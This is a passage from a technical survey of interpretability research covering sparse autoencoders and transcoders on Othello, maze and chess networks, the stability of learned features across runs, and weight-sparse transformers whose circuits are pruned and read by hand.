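The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalizes feature activity, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. A popular alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ highest feature scores for each input, setting the rest to zero.

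Suppose a network has two activations and a dictionary of three features with directions $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 1)$ and $c = (0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder scores each feature by its dot product with the input, with all offsets at zero, and $k = 1$, so only the highest-scoring feature stays active. The input $(3, 4)$ gets scores of 3, 4 and 5, so $c$ stays active and the decoder returns $5c = (3, 4)$, which matches the input exactly. The input $(3, 1)$ gets scores of 3, 1 and 2.6, so $a$ stays active and the decoder returns $3a = (3, 0)$, which leaves a reconstruction error of 1 in the second activation.

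With the penalty version, $c$ would also be the better choice for the input $(3, 4)$. The sum $3a + 4b$ is an equally perfect copy, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ its penalty is 0.7, against 0.5 for $5c$. Using $4.95c$ is slightly better still, because the penalty falls by more than the error rises. This effect is called shrinkage. Karvonen and colleagues reduce it by replacing $f_i$ in the penalty with $f_i^p$ and lowering $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training, which makes the penalty behave more like a count of active features.

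The example also shows a problem with the sparsity penalty. Suppose the network stores $a$ and $b$ as two separate facts that are often true together. The penalty still favors giving the combination its own feature, since one active feature is penalized less than two.

A transcoder has the same parts as an autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Zhang (2026) explains in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* that an autoencoder breaks up the information present at some point in the network, whereas a transcoder breaks up the computation a layer performs. A transcoder feature therefore has two directions to interpret, one for what it reads from the residual stream and one for what it writes back. In an Othello network, an autoencoder feature might represent "the opponent has a disc on D5", while a transcoder feature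 might carry out a step such as "if someone has just played C5, mark D5 as flipped".

### Recovering the Othello board

Othello-GPT was an obvious place to test autoencoders because linear probes had already recovered the board state from its activations. The first results were discouraging. In early 2024, researchers trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on layer 6 of their own Othello network. Probes could accurately read 180 facts about the contents of individual squares, but autoencoder features could do so for only 9. All 9 concerned whether a square was empty, which is the easy part of the board to work out.

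The researchers soon raised the count to 33 by looking at earlier layers and giving the encoder and decoder separate weights. Their network was also much weaker than the original Othello-GPT, predicting illegal moves about 5% of the time, but another team reported very similar results on the original.

Critics replied that nobody had promised features for single squares. One of the autoencoder's features was active when the squares from F2 to F6 were all white, which is readable but was not on the list of 180. The researchers answered that this worried them because the network contained a description of the board that people could understand, and the autoencoder's features, though also understandable, left out most of it.

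Karvonen and colleagues made this disagreement measurable. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on Othello-GPT and more than 500 on a similar network trained on 16 million human chess games, again at layer 6. They scored the autoencoders in two ways, both based on the F1 score. F1 combines precision (how often a fact is true when a feature is active) with recall (how often the feature is active when the fact is true), and it equals 1 when both are perfect.

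Coverage takes each fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", finds the single feature that best detects it, and averages those features' F1 scores. Board reconstruction instead lets features work together. It labels each feature with every fact that is true at least 95% of the time when the feature is active, then rebuilds new boards by combining the labels of all the active features. These were the best scores, alongside those of autoencoders trained on a network with random weights:

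| | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The feature for F2 to F6 shows how coverage can be so much lower than reconstruction. As a detector for a disc on F4, it has high precision but very low recall, because F4 is often white when the others aren't, so it adds little to coverage. But whenever it is active, it fills in five squares of the board at once. Enough features like this can be used to rebuild nearly the whole board without a dedicated feature for any square. The autoencoder does recover the board, but often in overlapping combinations, as expected from the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$.

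The Othello coverage score may also be too low. Cao and colleagues, who reused the benchmark in November 2026, point out that its code divides by 192 facts but scores only 128 of them because it skips empty squares, so no autoencoder can score above 0.667. If the published 0.52 has this problem, the corrected figure is about 0.78. The probes' 0.99 is above that ceiling, so it must have been calculated differently, and the real gap in coverage is probably smaller than the table shows.

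Some researchers think probes are the wrong standard. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) compares autoencoders with probes on Othello-GPT and reports that autoencoders give more robust and better-separated features, while probes mainly detect whatever is useful for classification. This is a fair objection in unknown domains, where there is no list of facts to train probes on, but when the contents of a board are known, probes still recover them more accurately.

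Zhang asked how many features follow a rule that a person could write down. He trained a small transformer on 5.7 million random games of 6-by-6 Othello, then trained a transcoder for each MLP layer and an autoencoder for the residual stream after each layer. Inserting any one of them into the network lowered its 99.62% accuracy on legal moves by at most 0.33 percentage points. For each feature, Zhang fitted a decision tree that used about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game to predict when the feature would be active.

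In the first layer, trees predicted 58% of the transcoder features almost perfectly (an F1 above 0.99). By the sixth and last layer, only 1.8% met that standard. For autoencoder features, the share fell from 36% to 6.8%. The readable early features were mostly simple records, such as "nobody has played square 27 yet". Later features seem to deal with captures in several directions, which are harder to state as a short rule.

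Zhang argues that because so little accuracy is lost, the unreadable features must reflect the network's own representations and not a bad fit. That doesn't quite follow, because Zhang trained the replacements to preserve the network's final predictions but didn't require them to reproduce the activations of the layer they replaced. A replacement could compute the right predictions in a somewhat different way, and its features would then only partly reflect those of the original network.

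Interventions at least show that the predictions depend on the features. In one game, Zhang swapped the activations of two first-layer features, one for "the latest move was square 32" and one for "the latest move was square 18". The probability of moves that are legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the one move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.

Editing the network's representation of the board worked less well. Setting nine layer 4 features about the opponent's disc on square 8 to zero raised the probability of a move that would be legal without the disc from 0.02% to 7.4%. But the probability of the moves that were legal only because of the disc fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%, which means much of the network's computation still reflected the disc's presence. The same edit had almost no effect at layers 2 and 3. All six of Zhang's interventions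 come from a single game, whereas the probe-based edits of Othello-GPT worked across 1,000 positions.

### Opening and closing passages in a maze

Autoencoders have been tested on maze-solving networks, where earlier attempts to edit a network along linear probe directions had failed. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to find the path through small mazes on a 7-by-7 grid. The input lists every open passage in random order, each as a pair of neighbouring cells followed by a semicolon, and then gives the start and the target. The network writes out the path cell by cell.

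The study examined two six-layer networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes, respectively. They differ mainly in how they represent the order of tokens. Stan uses a separate learned vector for each position in the input, while Terry uses rotary encoding, which builds relative positions into the comparison of queries and keys.

In both networks, first-layer attention heads attend from each semicolon to one or both of the cells just before it, usually one or three tokens back, and copy information about them to the semicolon. The network has to join the two cells into a single fact, which it does at the semicolon, but it doesn't have to infer the passages because the input already lists them.

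Spies and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the residual stream after this layer and used decision trees to find the features that indicated each passage. Terry had one feature per passage, while Stan had both a feature specific to each passage and a generic one that appeared at semicolons for every passage. A second autoencoder trained on Stan found the same arrangement. This arrangement may explain why the probes had failed, because a probe has only one direction for each passage, and editing along it would have disturbed the generic feature too.

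The features also matched the behavior of the attention heads. When Spies and colleagues removed a head's contribution for a particular passage, the autoencoder feature for that passage changed, and the division of the maze among the heads matched the attention analysis. This agreement is better evidence than a plausible label because the attention analysis started from the network's weights and the autoencoder from its activations.

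They then tried to change the network's internal representation of the maze. To add a passage, they set its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had observed. To remove one, they set its feature to zero. In one example with Terry, switching on the feature for a passage between cells (1,2) and (1,3) made the network take a route through a wall that was still there in the input. They tested each passage on 200 mazes and counted an edit as successful if the network's path fitted the changed maze.

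Adding passages worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the network relies more on signs that a passage exists than on signs that it doesn't. Another possibility is that the two cells remain in the input after the removal, so later layers can still attend to them directly. Edits to Othello-GPT's board also failed when they covered too few layers.

The evidence for this difference comes only from Terry. Every removal failed in Stan, but for an unrelated reason. Testing a removal requires a maze with one extra passage, and Stan can't handle inputs longer than those in its training data. Adding a passage through its feature worked in Stan 35% of the time, even though writing the same passage into the input would have made Stan fail. So Stan could make some use of a maze with more passages than any in its training data, provided the input stayed short.

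Most of the autoencoder's features were not like this. In both networks, the most common kind was active in a scattered pattern that Spies and colleagues found hard to interpret. They thought a stronger sparsity penalty might remove such features. The readable features were the ones they had specifically searched for using decision trees.

### Following a chess network's choice of move

Chess networks are large enough to play well, and their features can be checked against the rules and concepts of chess. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) analyzed BT4, a 15-layer network from the open-source Leela Chess Zero project. BT4 plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. In a single pass, it finds 99.6% of forced mates in one move and 71% of mates in five.

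They trained a transcoder for every MLP layer and a similar sparse replacement for every attention layer. The attention version has thousands of tiny heads, each of which moves a single number between squares, with only a few active at once. The activation of such a feature on square $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, (w \cdot x_j)$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention from square $i$ to square $j$ and $w$ is the feature's read direction. Each term in the sum shows how much one square contributed, so a person can see where the information came from. Each replacement has 16,384 features, and 30 are active on any given square.

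Three chess players rated features without knowing which kind they were looking at. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how consistently a feature responded to one thing, transcoder features averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, against 2.05 for the network's own MLP neurons. Lin and colleagues also wrote rules for a selection of features and measured how well each rule fitted:

| What the feature marks | Precision | Recall |
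|---|---|---|
| A square with an opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| An opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97% | 87% |
| A square that an opponent's rook covers along its row | 99% | 24% |
| A rook or queen that will be lost to a check | 72% | 12% |

The input already contains the position of every piece, so the knight feature is not a discovery about the network's world model. Threats are more interesting, since the network has to work them out. But the threat features have low recall, and the last one is inactive in 88% of the cases that fit its description. Lin and colleagues think that their rules are broader than the features, and that the network divides these situations more finely. That may be right, but a person can't yet use the description to predict when the feature will be active, so it is only partly readable by the definition used here.

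The most informative test is a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, slightly below the 35.8% it gives to a pawn capture on g7. It gives 26.1% to a queen capture on d7. Lin and colleagues traced which features affected each move.

The mate works because a white bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7 and the black rook on f7 does not cover h7. Three attention features carry the bishop's control from d3 to h7. Cutting that link lowered the mating move's probability only to 23.4%. Subtracting double each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%, but this pushes the activations past zero, to values that may never occur naturally. Copying the "covered by a rook" feature from g7 to h7, as though the rook defended the pawn, lowered the probability to 9.3%.

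They then looked for the reason BT4 hesitated. When they removed White's pawn from g2, the network gave the mate 91.7%. When they left the pawn in place but ablated a first-layer feature that detects it on g2, the figure was 90.6%. Ablating the feature had nearly the same effect as removing the pawn, but this mainly confirms that the feature detects pawns.

Their explanation for the pawn's effect is that it makes BT4 overvalue defence, but the evidence for this is weaker. Strongly suppressing a feature related to exchanging queens raised the mate by only 3.6 points, and copying a feature for rook threats to a different square lowered the pawn capture by 3.2. Both changes are far too small to explain a jump of more than 60 points, so most of the pawn's effect remains unexplained.

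The network seems to compute its candidate moves largely separately. Lin and colleagues found that, across many positions, the 100 most influential features for each of its top two moves overlapped by an average of 7%, or 1.6% when it strongly favoured one of them. The study covers one network, and its accounts of individual positions depend on people interpreting the features by hand, since language models still did this unreliably.

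### Does the dictionary describe the network or the tool?

The replacements for BT4 are also incomplete. They explain more than 60% of the variance in each layer's output but could still miss a substantial part, especially in the middle attention layers. These gaps don't affect the interventions, because Lin and colleagues made them in the original network rather than an approximate copy. However, their account of a move can't include anything the replacements miss, however much it contributed. This was hardly an issue in the maze networks, where swapping in the autoencoder's reconstruction left the output unchanged.

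The choice of autoencoder matters too. Cao and colleagues compared eight types on Othello-GPT after matching them to use roughly 200 active features per position. Their scores for reconstructing the board ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. The network and the board were the same throughout, so a poor score can't be taken as a sign that the network represents the board poorly. (Some of the eight had been trained on rescaled activations, which may account for part of the spread.)

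Even autoencoders of the same type can learn different features when their random starting weights differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs on the same data in the same order, changing only those weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The pairs shared 42% of 32,768 features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

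Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the share of unmatched features. With nine trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run misses concepts that another would have found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's dictionary of features is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a list of the features the model really uses.

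Making the dictionary larger has mixed effects. Karvonen and colleagues found that 8,192 features described the board better than 4,096, even when standard measures rated the two sizes equally. But Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between runs falls as dictionaries grow. Features can also split into narrower ones, or fail to activate on cases that a narrower feature covers. For example, a feature for words starting with L may not activate on "lion" because another feature activates instead. The label "starts with L" would then wrongly predict that the first feature activates on that word.

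*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against the claim that sparse features are arbitrary. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in either almost all of the other runs or almost none.

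The stable features, which kept recurring, contributed most to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing some of them from the reconstruction with removing four times as many unstable features, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. Removing the unstable features damaged both the reconstruction and the predictions much less. Unstable features also tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation, whereas stable ones more often tracked phrases and meanings.

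Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features from different runs occupy much the same region of activation space, even though the individual directions differ. Similarly, any two perpendicular axes can describe every point on a flat map, and nothing in the map makes north and east the correct choice. On this view, each run finds the same underlying structure but describes part of it with different axes. They could also pool features from several runs and build a new autoencoder mostly from stable ones, with almost no loss in reconstruction.

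This makes the disagreement between runs less alarming but doesn't remove it. GPT-2 is a small model, and Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder directions to match, which is a looser test than Paulo and Belrose used. The lowest overlap was in Llama 3, a much larger model with a much larger dictionary. A reproducible region is also less useful to a reader than a reproducible feature, because people attach labels to individual features. And a small average effect on predictions is weak evidence about a concept that matters only in rare situations, which may be the kind a safety audit is looking for.

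Interpretability alone is no evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights also produced features with plausible automatically generated explanations. In board games, which provide a stronger check, autoencoders trained on random networks recovered almost nothing of the board, so the 0.95 for Othello must depend on something the network had learned.

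When the world a network models is unknown, a missing feature is as ambiguous as a failed probe. For example, if an autoencoder finds no feature for deception, the network may spread the concept over several features, or an autoencoder trained from a different random seed might have found one.

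## How is a transformer trained with most of its weights at zero?

To make a transformer weight-sparse, researchers train it in the usual way but set all except the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every update. They keep every weight at first and gradually keep fewer. They can then study the network's own neurons and connections, without a separate autoencoder whose features might not belong to the network.

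### From compression to readability

Engineers first removed weights from neural networks to save memory and energy. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) point out in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* that fetching a number from memory outside the chip can take hundreds of times more energy than adding two numbers. They trained a network, removed every weight below a threshold, and then trained the remaining weights again. This method, called pruning, cut the image classifier AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. With retraining, accuracy began to fall only when a tenth of the connections were left, rather than a third. The size of a weight is only a rough guide to its importance. Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1990, instead estimates how much deleting each weight would raise the network's error, but this takes more computation.

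Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, built the pruning into training. If a network starts dense, $S$ is the target fraction of weights at zero, and $p$ is the share of the pruning period that has passed, the fraction at zero is

$$S\left(1 - (1 - p)^3\right)$$

When the target is to set 90% of the weights to zero, about 79% are already zero halfway through pruning. Pruning therefore removes most weights early, when many are redundant, and gives the network time to adjust to the later removals. One image classifier's performance dropped severely partway through pruning, then recovered almost as quickly as it had fallen.

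In 2020, researchers tried pruning as a way to make networks readable. They cut a small network that recognises handwritten digits from 26,432 weights to 539, which lowered its accuracy from over 95% to 90.5%. A diagram of every remaining calculation still had 963 points and 1,173 lines, and was hard to follow. They got a clearer diagram by pruning the later layers and leaving the first almost intact, since they could display the weights of each first-layer neuron as a picture. This network kept 95% of its weights and was 93.5% accurate. Its score for the digit 2 was constant, so it answered "2" whenever the other digits scored low enough.

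They also pruned a network that plays Cartpole, a game of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and found that it ignored the cart's velocity yet still got the maximum score. But pruned convolutional image networks, which apply the same small filter across an image, still produced huge diagrams, so the number of weights alone is evidently a poor measure of readability.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, made only a network's last layer sparse. In an image classifier, that layer normally combines 2,048 features to score each class. They refitted it with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, and found that about 20 features per class were enough for nearly the same accuracy. They also showed people five of the features for an unnamed class and asked which of three images the model would score highest for it. People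 were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% by guessing.

The sparse layer also exposed a flaw in a model that detects toxic comments. Its developers had trained it not to treat mentions of religion or nationality as toxic, but it learned to treat them as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding the word "christianity" to some toxic comments made the model classify them as non-toxic. But the layer's features came from a dense network, so people needed other tools to work out what each one meant.

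Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the neurons of a language model and left its connections dense. They replaced the usual activation function with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

which multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax share of the whole layer. A layer with values $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ stays almost the same, whereas $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ shrinks to a quarter in every entry. A concept therefore keeps its strength if it sits on one neuron and loses it if it is spread over many. In blinded tests, the share of neurons that a person could quickly explain rose from 35% to 60%.

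On its own, this change made models perform like ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a step that rescales the activations restored the lost performance, but Elhage and colleagues suspect that it did so partly by letting spread-out concepts back in at low strength. The change may have made some features easier to read by making others harder to read.

Softmax linear units don't limit how many other neurons each neuron interacts with. An online note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, distinguishes features that are rarely active from features that have few connections to one another. Setting most weights to zero guarantees few connections if we treat the neurons and the entries of the residual stream as the features.

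### Keeping the largest weights

Gao and colleagues applied this constraint throughout a transformer, in work released in November 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. OpenAI's plain-language account, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes the aim as a network with many more neurons than usual, each with only a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

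The models resemble GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Most have 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 entries, and read up to 256 tokens at a time. The training data was Python code written by larger OpenAI models. It included 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive code, in the hope that interesting circuits would appear even in small models, and 25 billion tokens of more typical code.

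At each training step, the standard algorithm AdamW updates every weight using running averages of recent gradients, which measure how the prediction error would change if a weight changed slightly. Gao and colleagues then keep the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights, including the one that holds the token vectors.

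Suppose three neurons can each read from three entries of the residual stream, and the matrix may have four nonzero weights. Each row holds the weights of one neuron, just after an AdamW update on the left and after the cut on the right:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & -0.1 & 0.3 \\ 0.05 & -0.7 & 0.2 \\ -0.4 & 0.15 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.7 & 0 \\ -0.4 & 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

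Signs don't matter for the ranking, so $-0.4$ stays and $0.3$ goes. The top two neurons now depend on a single entry each.

A weight at zero can become nonzero again because AdamW still computes an update for it. If the next update moves the top right weight from 0 to 0.35 and the bottom left one from $-0.4$ to $-0.3$, the top right weight replaces the bottom left one among the four largest in magnitude. It must do so in a single update, or it is reset to zero. In Zhu and Gupta's method, by contrast, a weight gets no updates while it is held at zero. Gao and colleagues think their own method could still explore the possible patterns of connections more efficiently.

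Ranking all the weights in a matrix together could leave some neurons with no connections, making them useless. Gao and colleagues therefore keep at least four nonzero weights for each neuron and attention channel. They later doubted this rule because it made predictions worse and may preserve neurons that contribute nothing.

Gao and colleagues also limit activations. Wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes something or writes back, a version of TopK keeps only the quarter of the values that are largest in absolute value. Of the four values 3, $-5$, 1 and 0.5, it would keep only $-5$. The residual stream itself has no such limit, though weight sparsity alone concentrated its activity in fewer entries. They found that some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between good predictions and small circuits, but too much made it worse.

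A zero activation can only mean "nothing here" if it stays zero as it passes through the network. GPT-2's normalization steps subtract the average from the activations, which would turn zeros into other numbers, so Gao and colleagues use a version that only divides by the activations' typical size.

One part of the model stays dense, a table with a score for every possible pair of successive tokens. The model adds the scores for the latest token to its final output, so the sparse weights don't have to encode which tokens tend to follow which. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. The published counts of nonzero weights evidently exclude it, since some are below 1 million. The table is easy to read because each entry has a simple meaning, but the model's predictions depend on it as well as on the sparse weights.

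Nearly all the weights in a mixture-of-experts model are nonzero, but the model uses different subsets of them for different tokens. In a weight-sparse model, the same connections are missing for every token, so one wiring diagram holds for all inputs. Gao and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, which might let a model use more nonzero weights before its computations start to overlap.

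### Going from dense to sparse

Gao and colleagues usually lower L0 in a straight line over the first half of training and then hold it at the target. For their largest and sparsest models, they stretched this to the first 80%. With a target of 1 weight in 1,000, a model on the usual schedule still has about half its weights a quarter of the way through training. They found that a long, gradual reduction helped substantially, although some schedules that dropped quickly in the first few steps ended with a similar loss. (The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better.)

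The gradual reduction helped only after the researchers also changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Sparser models need larger updates, so the researchers multiplied the usual rate by $1/\sqrt{L_0}$. When $L_0$ falls to a hundredth of its starting value, this factor grows tenfold. Because large updates can make training unstable, they raised the rate gradually over the first 1% of training and capped the typical size of the gradients, a step they found essential.

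Because of a bug, the schedule took the token vectors, the final matrix and the neurons' offsets from dense to sparse in a few steps in the middle of training. Gao and colleagues left the bug in because fixing it seemed to make both the predictions and the circuits very slightly worse.

They also tested a well-known alternative that replaces the count of nonzero weights with a smooth approximation, which training can reduce directly. On a small language-modelling task, it gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity. Training on more tokens lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so a model that predicts better isn't necessarily easier to read.

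### More neurons, the same number of weights

Gao and colleagues trained models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights and 7.4 million to 1.9 billion weights in total. They set the two numbers separately, so they could widen a model by adding neurons and residual-stream entries without changing the number of nonzero weights (L0).

A wider model is more expressive because it has more choice about where to put its nonzero weights. Four nonzero weights can form 1,820 different patterns in a 4-by-4 matrix, but 635,376 in an 8-by-8 one. It takes 10.8 bits of information to specify one of the patterns in the small matrix and 19.3 bits in the large one. In general, naming one position out of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so naming all the nonzero positions takes roughly

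$$L_0 \log_2 N$$

bits. (This is a slight overestimate, since the order in which we name them doesn't matter.) The wider model can also do anything the narrower one can by leaving its extra neurons unused. And with the same number of weights spread over more neurons, each neuron has fewer connections on average.

When Gao and colleagues widened a model at fixed L0, its predictions improved and its circuits got smaller. Lowering L0 at fixed width also made circuits smaller, but predictions got worse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that larger sparse models can have smaller circuits at the same performance, or better performance at the same level of interpretability.

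Research on compression had already shown the advantage of width. Zhu and Gupta compared two versions of the image classifier MobileNet, each with 0.46 million nonzero weights. The version pruned from a wide network labelled 61.8% of images correctly, compared with 50.6% for a narrow dense one. But they also found that removing too many weights lost this advantage. In their language models, a medium-sized network with 3 million weights left predicted better than a large one with 3.3 million left. They recommended starting with a network five to ten times larger than the one wanted. The sparsest models of Gao and colleagues have about a thousand times more weights in total than nonzero ones, which would make little sense if compression were the goal.

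### Finding the circuit for one task

Even a very sparse model has around a million connections, too many to read at once. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable is a set and `+=` if it is a string.

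For each task, they look for the smallest group of nodes that can do it. Every node gets an on/off switch, including each single read from or write to the residual stream. The switches have the same settings for all tokens and all examples of the task. If $x_i$ is the activation of node $i$ and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average over the training data, the rest of the network receives

$$x_i' = \sigma(\tau_i)\, x_i + \bigl(1 - \sigma(\tau_i)\bigr)\,\bar{x}_i$$

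where $\tau_i$ is a number between $-1$ and 1, and $\sigma(\tau_i)$ is 1 if $\tau_i$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A node that is on works normally, while a node that is off stays frozen at its average. The model's own weights don't change. The pruning algorithm adjusts only the values of $\tau_i$, to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + c \times \text{number of nodes switched on}$$

The function $\sigma$ jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so the gradient is zero because a small change in $\tau_i$ has no effect. Gao and colleagues therefore use a surrogate gradient, which substitutes the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve for that of the jump only when computing gradients.

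Suppose $c$ is 0.0001 and a node is on with $\tau_i = 0.1$, where the slope of the smooth curve is about 0.25. If turning the node up lowers the task loss at a rate of 0.02, the gradient is $0.25 \times (0.0001 - 0.02)$, or about $-0.005$, and training raises $\tau_i$. If the node has no effect on the task, only the penalty $c$ remains, so the gradient is $0.25 \times 0.0001 = 0.000025$. Then $\tau_i$ gradually falls below zero, which switches the node off. A node that is off can switch back on because the smooth curve still has a nonzero slope when $\tau_i$ is negative.

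The algorithm then searches for the smallest number of nodes with which the circuit reaches a target loss, normally 0.15. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of about 86% has this loss. Pruned circuits are often overconfident or underconfident, so Gao and colleagues also rescale and shift the circuits' final scores, though they say it is unclear whether this is principled.

The results depend heavily on the settings of the search, such as $c$. For each model and task, an automatic tuner ran the pruning 256 times, and the first runs were generally poor. A published circuit is therefore the smallest that the search found, and a smaller one may exist. Still, at every target, pruning with learned switches produced much smaller circuits than a simpler method that ranks nodes by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on the task.

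Freezing nodes at their averages affects which ones end up in the circuit. A common alternative, activation patching, replaces a node's activation with its value on a paired example. In the task about sets and strings, paired examples create the variable differently but give it the same name. The nodes that carry the name have similar activations in both, so patching them would change little and they would look irrelevant, even though the model needs the name to find the right variable. Freezing those nodes at their averages removes the name, so the search has to keep them in the circuit. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that patching made it easier to get good scores but gave unsatisfying circuits.

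### Counting a circuit's connections

Gao and colleagues measure a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. The simplest MLP circuit has three nodes (a read from one residual-stream entry, a neuron and a write to one entry) and two edges. To summarise a model, they take the geometric mean of its circuit sizes over the 20 tasks, so that one very large circuit doesn't dominate. For two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, whereas the ordinary average is 505.

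Counting edges somewhat favours sparse models, because the algorithm can remove an edge only by removing a whole node. If ten neurons in a dense model read from the same ten entries, those 20 nodes have 100 edges between them. In a weight-sparse model, the same 20 nodes might have only 15. Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be ideal, but they pruned nodes because it is computationally simpler. Pruning edges could shrink the dense circuits too.

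A person has fewer connections to trace in the sparse circuit, so the advantage isn't merely an artefact. But Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability.

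## What do weight-sparse transformers compute, and can people read it?

Weight-sparse transformers trained on Python track simple facts about the code they read, such as which quotation mark opened a string. For a few of these facts, people have traced the computation from the input tokens to the prediction, through circuits much smaller than those in comparable dense models. But these facts are only fragments of a world model, and nobody seems to have tried the method on a game or simulation whose true state is known.

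### Circuits a sixteenth of the size

Gao and colleagues compared a weight-sparse model with a dense one that had about the same pretraining loss on Python code. For each of their 20 tasks, they pruned both models to the smallest circuit that reached a given loss on the task. The sparse model's average circuit had roughly a sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. This ratio was about the same at every target loss, not only the usual 0.15. Lower target losses required more edges, but the researchers could make the circuits as accurate as they liked.

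The tasks are easy for a programmer. In one, a file's name shows whether the program should open it for reading or for writing. In another, a loop needs `enumerate` if it has two variables and `range` if it has one. Others involve swapping two variables or telling a dictionary from a list.

Because the two models had similar losses, the sparse model's smaller circuits can't be a side effect of its being worse at Python. The sparse model does take far more compute to train. Its circuits are also necessary, since performance on a task collapsed when Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit for that task. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, ablating the neurons that fitted a rule often failed to suppress the move.

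"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" compares many models by pretraining loss and average circuit size. Models with the same total number of weights but different numbers of nonzero weights (L0) form a curve called the capability-interpretability frontier. Along this curve, lower loss comes with larger circuits. Widening the models shifts the whole curve towards lower loss and smaller circuits.

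Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, found a similar trade-off when they limited activations and left the weights dense. They trained 35 small models on children's stories, varying the number $K$ of neurons that could be active at once in an MLP layer and the layer's width $M$, as a multiple of the residual stream's. The loss roughly followed

$$\mathcal{L} = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

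Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 therefore raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times wider brings it back down.

Average circuit sizes in Gao and colleagues' plot of the frontier range from roughly 500 to 4,000 edges, which is too many to read quickly. The two circuits they drew edge by edge have 9 and 4 edges. They picked tasks that looked simple and then trimmed the circuits further by hand, so the examples below come from the most readable end of the range.

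### Closing a string

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits from two models and spent about a researcher-day on each. In that time, they removed unnecessary nodes that the automatic search had left in and checked their descriptions of the remaining nodes by replacing activations.

In the string task, the model receives text such as `print("circuits` and must predict whether `")` or `')` comes next. The opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token, so the model has to distinguish `("` from `('`.

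The vectors for these two tokens put their signals in separate entries of the residual stream. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine the signals and write to two other entries. One entry, the "quote detector", is positive at either kind of opening quote. The other, the "quote type classifier", is positive at a double quote and negative at a single quote.

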